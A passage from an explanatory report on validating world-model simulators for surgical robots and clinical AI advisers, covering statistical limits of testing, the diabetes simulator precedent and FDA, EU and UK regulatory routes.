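| Cosmos-H-Dreams | Yes | Six robot policies on four suturing tasks | Correlation 0.70; success underestimated by 12 percentage points |

Zbinden and colleagues ran each policy ten times per task on the real robot. They then started the simulator from the first camera frame of each real run. The policy used the latest frame to select its next movements, the simulator generated the next 12 frames, and this cycle repeated. At the end, a video classifier built on V-JEPA 2 labeled the task as a success or failure. Its labels agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

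A correlation of 0.76 means policies with more success in the simulator also tended to have more success on the robot. This helps a developer decide which policies to test on real hardware. The correlation is much weaker evidence about how often a policy fails. A policy that succeeds in five of ten real runs could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, so even the real results are imprecise. The pooled correlation may also partly reflect that some tasks are harder than others, which a simulator could reproduce without distinguishing one policy from another.

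For Cosmos-H-Dreams, the correlation between simulator and robot results varied by task. It was 0.77 for pushing the needle through the pad, −0.39 for passing it between instruments and −0.24 for tying a knot. In the last two tasks, policies that did better in the simulator tended to do worse on the robot. These figures are very uncertain because only six policies were tested. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 0.97 for the first correlation and about −0.9 to 0.6 for the second. But Gamazo Tejero and colleagues found a plausible cause, which is that the faster model sometimes invents the shape of a thread where it crosses itself. They conclude that it can't yet replace slower simulation for fine two-handed work.

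The error also changed direction. The first simulator made policies look more successful than they were, for example by letting a needle snap into a badly aligned gripper, while the faster one made them look less successful. Developers therefore can't use the bias measured in one version to correct the next.

Tests on tissue are much smaller. Zbinden and colleagues compared nine attempts at steps in removing a gallbladder from pig tissue, and counted seven successes on the robot and eight in the simulator. The totals are close, but nine attempts are too few to show whether the simulator is accurate.

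The Open-H simulator has the broadest training data of the three but the weakest test. The full Open-H collection contains 780 hours of video and robot movements from more than 50 institutions. Nelson and colleagues replayed recorded movements in the simulator and compared 72 generated frames, about seven seconds, with the original video. Errors were larger for tissue than for bench exercises. They acknowledge that the pixel measures can't show whether an instrument is in the right place or whether the tissue responds plausibly. The test also doesn't cover what the simulator does when a policy reacts to generated frames, because no real video exists for comparison.

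Nelson and colleagues used the earlier simulator sensibly in developing their own robot policy, GR00T-H. They screened versions in simulation, then tested the final one on a real robot. It completed the whole suturing sequence in 5 of 20 attempts, while the three rival policies never completed it. In separate tests on pork belly, it succeeded in 64% of attempts at individual steps. A full suture there took 29 steps, so if failures were independent, even a policy that succeeded at each step 98% of the time would complete only about 56% of sutures. When a policy fails as often as GR00T-H did, 20 real attempts are enough to show that it isn't ready. No simulator in the table has been compared with reality on failures as rare as one in 10,000.

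### When the simulator has the same blind spot

Zbinden and colleagues trained both the simulator and the robot policies on the same suturing recordings, which can make a test circular. If no recording shows a needle breaking, the policy doesn't learn how to respond to a break and the simulator doesn't learn to generate one. The policy could then complete a million simulated sutures without a needle ever breaking. By the rule of three, its failure rate would be below three in a million, but that bound would apply only to suturing in which needles don't break.

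Zbinden and colleagues trained one version of the simulator on successes alone and another on both successes and failures. According to human reviewers, the first overestimated the policies' success rate by 32.5 percentage points and the second by 14. A shortage of failures could also affect the Open-H simulator, since most of its recordings show successful work.

Training on a wider range of video may help. Genie 3 was trained on far more than Waymo's own recordings, so Waymo's simulator can show events that its cars have never encountered. But the events still have to unfold correctly. A convincing video of an elephant, for example, doesn't establish whether the elephant's movements or lidar reflections are realistic.

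Better evidence comes from rare events that neither the system nor the simulator has learned from. In a 2021 study, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. The situations came from crash records, so they didn't depend on what Waymo's cars had encountered. But the outcomes still depended on the simulator, and avoiding known crashes doesn't rule out new kinds.

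Developers of surgical simulators could do something similar by collecting failures after training ends. If the simulator is given the starting frames and movements from 100 real failed attempts and reproduces only 60 of the failures, it misses 40%. That miss rate would be more useful for a safety case than a close match on ordinary sutures.

In medicine, the same circularity arises when researchers train a treatment policy and a simulated patient on one hospital database. A drug reaction that nobody recorded would be missing from both.

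### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2 is a more direct test of world models, because its planner uses the learned transition model to control the robot. Assran and colleagues tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which maps images to movements without rollouts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
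| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The results support planning with a world model, but the two systems also differed in training data and architecture, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the rollouts. With 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% result runs from 56% to 94%. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

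For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave V-JEPA 2 a picture of the final goal and two intermediate pictures, one with the object grasped and one with it near its destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same kind of planner with only the final picture, and it failed in all 50 attempts with the cup and all 50 with the box. To reach the goal, the robot first has to make movements that take it further from the final picture, and the planner rejects such movements.

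The researchers then added a second world model that plans in larger steps and sets intermediate goals for the first. The success rate rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box. Since the lower-level model had the same architecture and training data in both tests, the hierarchy very probably caused the improvement.

The 50 failures also show a limit of the rule of three, which assumes that attempts are independent. If all 50 were independent, the rule would put the planner's success rate below 6%. But the attempts consisted of ten arrangements of objects, each tried five times, and repeats of an arrangement usually had the same outcome. With effectively ten independent trials, the upper bound is closer to 26%. A record without failures is likewise weaker evidence of safety when a system has met the same few situations repeatedly.

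Success rates for later models in the V-JEPA family still vary widely with the task and the planner. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts in a robot-arm test environment and never placed an object. Replacing only its transition model raised the overall success rate to 58.3%. The Slot-JEPA model, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1%.

The largest successor is Meta's *RoboJEPA*. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained transition models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They ran more than 50,000 planning episodes on real and simulated robots. Larger models made better forecasts and completed more tasks. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

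Zholus and colleagues also found that a model's forecasting error was strongly correlated with its success in planning, and they suggest measuring that error in place of some tests on real robots. Doing the same in medicine would be dangerous because doctors choose treatments partly by how they expect patients to fare. This confounding by indication can make a model that forecasts accurately wrong about a drug's effect. The problem doesn't arise with a robot's gripper, which doesn't close in response to signs that the cup is about to fall.

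### What carries over to medicine

Hospitals can also count exposure, because a report of "no serious incidents" means little without the number of uses. At the rate assumed for the earlier trial, its 360 wards would enrol 30,000 patients in just over eight months.

But the rule of three only works for failures that people can recognise, and recognising them is much harder in medicine. A car trip normally ends without a crash, so a crash stands out. In septic shock, many patients die whatever the doctor does, so an extra death doesn't stand out. Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care and the adviser kills one more in every 10,000. By the sample-size formula used for the trial, detecting that increase by comparing death rates would take about 250 million patients per arm. The rule still works for harms that reviewers may be able to identify individually, such as a tenfold overdose, but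 not for a slightly wrong dose that contributes to a very sick patient's death.

Near misses are more promising because they are common enough to reveal a problem early, as the school bus cases did. Cars record hard braking and minor contacts, and intensive-care monitors record blood pressure continuously. A hospital could count every time a patient's pressure fell below 55 mmHg after a doctor followed the adviser, or every time a nurse stopped a dangerous dose. Near-miss counts still need checking against serious outcomes, because fewer near misses don't guarantee fewer deaths, as with the heart drugs described earlier.

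Outcomes also take longer to measure. Software engineers know about a crash within seconds, but counting deaths within 90 days takes three months, and an update during that time can restart the count.

Patients differ more than roads do, and in ways that staff may not record. Suppose 30,000 patients use the adviser without a recognised harm, and 1% of them have severe liver disease. The upper bound on the rate of harm is one in 10,000 for all patients, but one in 100 for the 300 with liver disease. Waymo can handle a similar gap by keeping its cars out of snow until it has tested them there. A hospital can likewise exclude patients with severe liver disease from the adviser, but only those who have already been diagnosed.

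## What evidence do regulators accept?

In December 2025, Nabla announced that its partnership with AMI Labs could make it the first company to bring "FDA-certifiable" AI agents to healthcare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. It decides whether a company may sell a particular product for a stated use, so the evidence has to be about that product. It doesn't certify devices, and it doesn't approve world models or language models in general. When Nabla wrote about the partnership again in March 2026, it left out "FDA-certifiable" and promised only "a credible regulatory pathway".

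### Three routes to the American market

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate-risk device similar to one already on sale (the predicate) | Substantial equivalence: the same intended use, and no technical difference that raises new kinds of safety question |
| De Novo classification | New type of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA sets for that type of device |
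| Premarket approval | Highest-risk device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device itself, usually from clinical trials |

Most AI devices go through 510(k). Of the 86 that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 took that route and two went through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Software that suggests a vasopressor dose couldn't easily use 510(k), because software that only displays a patient's blood pressure has a different intended use and so wouldn't be a suitable predicate.

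None of the routes favours an architecture, and all are open to language models. McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 a company called UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's decision covers a narrow task. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* explains that the software collects blood glucose readings and symptoms in conversation, then carries out insulin instructions that a physician has fully defined. The language model doesn't choose the dose, as a planner would.

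As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced FDA authorisation for a device it calls a world model. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Some of those devices may contain a learned transition model under another name.

The FDA has authorised devices that forecast a patient's state and act on the forecast. Control-IQ, which received De Novo classification in December 2019, predicts blood glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts an insulin pump. But it deals with one well-understood system, and its developers could draw on equations for how insulin acts that had been developed over decades.

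### Software that needs no FDA review

Some software for doctors is not legally a device at all, because Congress exempted it in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
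- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

An adviser that analyses the continuous signal from a pressure sensor in an artery would probably fail the first condition. The fourth is a problem for many learned world models, because a doctor can check a rule such as "raise the dose if the pressure is below 65" but not a state of 4,096 unlabelled numbers, like Clin-JEPA's. An exempt adviser could reach hospitals without the FDA seeing its evidence.

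The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said this revision and a companion document would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

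### A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

The best precedent for using simulated patients as evidence comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), so developers used to test their algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

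In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. The University of Virginia said that its researchers could begin human tests based on simulations alone, and that this cut development from several years to six months.

The simulator is a set of equations for the movement of glucose and insulin between parts of the body. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give this one for how fast tissues take up glucose under the influence of insulin, here in simplified notation:

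U = (V₀ + V₁X) × G / (K + G)

G is the amount of glucose in the tissues and X is the strength of insulin's action. V₀, V₁ and K differ from person to person. Stronger insulin action increases uptake, but uptake levels off at high glucose levels because the last fraction approaches 1.

Each virtual patient is one set of values for all such parameters. The 2008 version had 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes two further parts, which simulated glucose sensor errors and the way pumps deliver insulin. An algorithm therefore had to handle faulty readings as well as differences between patients. A simulated day took less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so developers could try extreme situations they could never deliberately create in a person.

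Some of the evidence behind the simulator was weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2008, adults without diabetes were the only group for which the developers had good data on how the parameters vary. They assumed that the parameters vary by the same amount in people with diabetes, then shifted some averages, for example by making insulin more effective in children. But they stated these assumptions openly, and other researchers could dispute each one.

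The simulator was also inaccurate at low glucose levels, where safety mattered most. Experiments had shown that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level, but the 2008 equations didn't describe this well, which would make hypoglycaemia look milder than it is. The equations also left out glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, and this omission would make hypoglycaemia look worse than it is.

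For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues added glucagon and replaced V₁X with V₁X(1 + r × risk). The risk term is zero at a patient's usual glucose level and grows as glucose falls, reaching its maximum at 60 mg/dl. They checked the change on data from 32 people with diabetes whose glucose had been deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a simplified model to the data above 60 mg/dl and used it to forecast the rest. As expected, the forecasts were too low, because the simplified model had no glucagon response. The test was not demanding, since any other cause of low forecasts would have given the same result.

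They also began discarding implausible virtual patients, including those whose combination of parameters was far from the average. That makes the population more realistic, but it could also remove rare patients for whom an algorithm is dangerous.

The simulator was credible mainly because the FDA accepted it for one narrow purpose. Insulin's effect on glucose appears within hours and is easy to measure, so closely supervised human tests would soon reveal any errors. Those tests were still required, and *Diabetes Technology* stresses that performing well in simulation doesn't guarantee the same in patients. Control-IQ, which grew out of the Virginia research, went through a six-month randomised trial with 168 people before it reached the market. Brown and colleagues reported in 2019 that users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%.

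Researchers disagree about how far simulation can replace animals even for this purpose. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody had used animals to design these algorithms since 2008. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulations can't include every disturbance a real device will meet, so tests in living animals or people are still necessary before clinical trials.

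### How a simulation earns credibility

Engineers have since turned this kind of reasoning into a standard method, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 as V&V 40. The FDA built on it in guidance from November 2023. The method starts with the question of interest, which is the decision to be made, and then defines the context of use, which is what the simulation will contribute to that decision. Model risk depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

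Suppose a team has a learned simulator of septic shock. If it uses the simulator only to choose which of three vasopressor advisers to run silently first, the model risk is low, because doctors won't see the advice. If it uses the same simulator as the only evidence for letting an adviser control a drug pump, the risk is very high, and the team would need much stronger evidence that the simulator is right.

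The evidence falls into three groups. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with reality. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results could change if the inputs and parameters are wrong.

The diabetes simulator can illustrate verification. Its equation for glucagon is

dH/dt = −nH + S

where H is the concentration of glucagon, S is the rate at which the body secretes it, and n is the rate at which the body clears it. If S is constant, H must settle at S/n, and its distance from that value must halve every 0.693/n minutes. With n = 0.1 per minute, that is about every seven minutes. If the program gives a different answer, it contains a mistake, and nobody needs a patient to find it.

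### Where learned world models strain the method

A learned transition model has no such equation. Engineers can verify that the program runs the network correctly and feeds each prediction into the next step, but the network may still have wrongly learned that noradrenaline lowers blood pressure. The mechanism consistency tests described earlier can catch some of these errors, but they check only the direction of an effect, not its size.

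Safety claims therefore have to depend more on validation, which is also harder because hospital records can't show how patients would fare under a planner's choices. Developers of the diabetes simulator could use experiments in which researchers set the insulin and glucose themselves. For vasopressors, the nearest equivalent would be randomised trials of different doses or blood-pressure targets.

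Uncertainty analysis is also harder to interpret for a neural network. In the diabetes simulator, a researcher can test what happens if a patient is 30% more sensitive to insulin than expected, and a clinician can judge whether that is plausible. Changing one of a network's millions of parameters by 30% has no medical meaning. Comparing several networks, as in the ensembles described earlier, only partly replaces this kind of analysis.

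A flaw is also harder to repair in a neural network, because retraining it to correct one drug effect can alter others. Dalla Man and colleagues, by contrast, corrected insulin's action at low glucose by changing one term in their model.

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes purely data-driven ones, so a developer can't apply it directly to a learned simulator. A draft FDA guidance from January 2025, on AI that produces evidence about drugs, uses similar steps: a question, a context of use, a risk assessment and a plan for establishing credibility. The method therefore carries over to data-driven models, except for some of its tests. Those tests need more research. A report by the US National Academies, cited by Fan and colleagues, calls verification, validation and uncertainty analysis foundational research needs for digital twins.

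### What does the FDA now expect of AI devices?

The FDA's firmest position is on updates. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can seek authorisation for certain changes in advance. The company submits a plan that describes each change, the tests the new version must pass, and the likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

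For the vasopressor adviser, a plan might cover retraining on new patients, as long as the new version passed tests on stored cases and in a silent run. It couldn't cover a change in intended use, such as letting the software control the pump. Such plans are still uncommon. Innolitics found references to them in the records of 12 of the 86 devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026.

Broader rules for AI devices are less settled. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their lifetime, and it later put the final version in the lower-priority half of its list of planned guidance.

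In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. One idea under consideration is to rate a device's risk on two axes: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A planner that controls a vasopressor pump would score high on both.

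Another idea is to test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm its performance clinically, an approach the FDA says is inspired by how physicians train and qualify. The benchmarks for AI agents could include planning and carrying out multi-step tasks safely, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Clinical confirmation could range from an analysis of past records to silent running or a randomised trial, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a treatment planner, past records alone would be too weak because of the confounding described earlier.

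EHRWorld would fit the paper's subject because it is a language model, and MeWM would fit because it generates scans. A JEPA system might not, because LeCun presents JEPA as an alternative to generative models, but the two axes would describe its risks just as well.

The paper also raises the possibility that the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA confidential information about it, which other companies could cite in their applications. This could suit AMI and Nabla, but filing the information wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Nabla would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

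### How much clinical evidence do authorised AI devices have?

FDA authorisation is often weak evidence that a device helps patients. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, including all 54 that the researchers considered high-risk, the public summaries described only retrospective studies.

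A larger and more recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), linked only 34 of the devices on the FDA's list to registered prospective trials. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The count may miss trials that companies never registered or that the FDA's summaries don't mention. A trial with deaths as its outcome would also be excessive for the many devices that only measure or highlight something on a scan, though not for a system that chooses drug doses in intensive care.

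### Europe and the United Kingdom

The word "certifiable" fits the European Union better, because organisations called notified bodies assess most devices of moderate or high risk there and issue certificates. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The vasopressor adviser would probably be in that class. Its developer would normally need a clinical investigation before selling it, and would have to keep collecting safety data afterwards.

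The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality control, automatic logging and human oversight. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a package of amendments delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the later date applying to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Device law already applies to the adviser during the delay.

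The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices in Great Britain, under rules that still derive from older EU law. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work out together how to test new AI devices.

### Do driving rules require more?

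Rules for automated driving generally combine a safety case with field monitoring. UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, requires manufacturers to monitor the system in use and to write a document, much like a safety case, explaining why it is free of unreasonable risk. A broader UN regulation, which reached its final drafting stage in January 2026, explicitly requires a safety case, along with monitoring.

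Two voluntary standards take the same approach. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a vision system misclassifying a shadow as an obstacle. It requires a reasoned judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, followed by monitoring in the field. UL 4600 centers on a safety case, which developers must update with data from the road.

Medical rules require monitoring or incident reports, but the FDA has no general requirement for a safety case. It made an exception in 2014, when it recommended one for infusion pumps after years of malfunctions. Software that suggests a noradrenaline dose may therefore have no safety case, even if the pump that delivers the drug has one.

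### Too weak or too slow?

By November 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed widely. Lunde thinks authorisation has moved ahead of clinical evidence. One proposed remedy, described in TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, would require companies to register prospective trials before clearance for all but the lowest-risk AI devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, which will not reassure people who share Lunde's worry. As noted earlier, monitoring could easily miss a slightly wrong vasopressor dose.

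Industry groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It supports the two-axis idea, however, and accepts that rules can be too lenient as well as too strict. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

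Both complaints can be right about different products. Requiring a randomised trial for every tool that measures a tumour would delay useful software for little gain in safety. The case for stricter rules is much stronger for planning systems, because neither equivalence to an older device nor accuracy on past records shows that following a plan helps patients. Requiring a trial before sale wouldn't keep these systems out of hospitals entirely, because American rules let researchers use an unauthorised device in a clinical study with suitable safeguards. That is how the first artificial pancreas algorithms moved from tests on virtual patients to tests on real ones.
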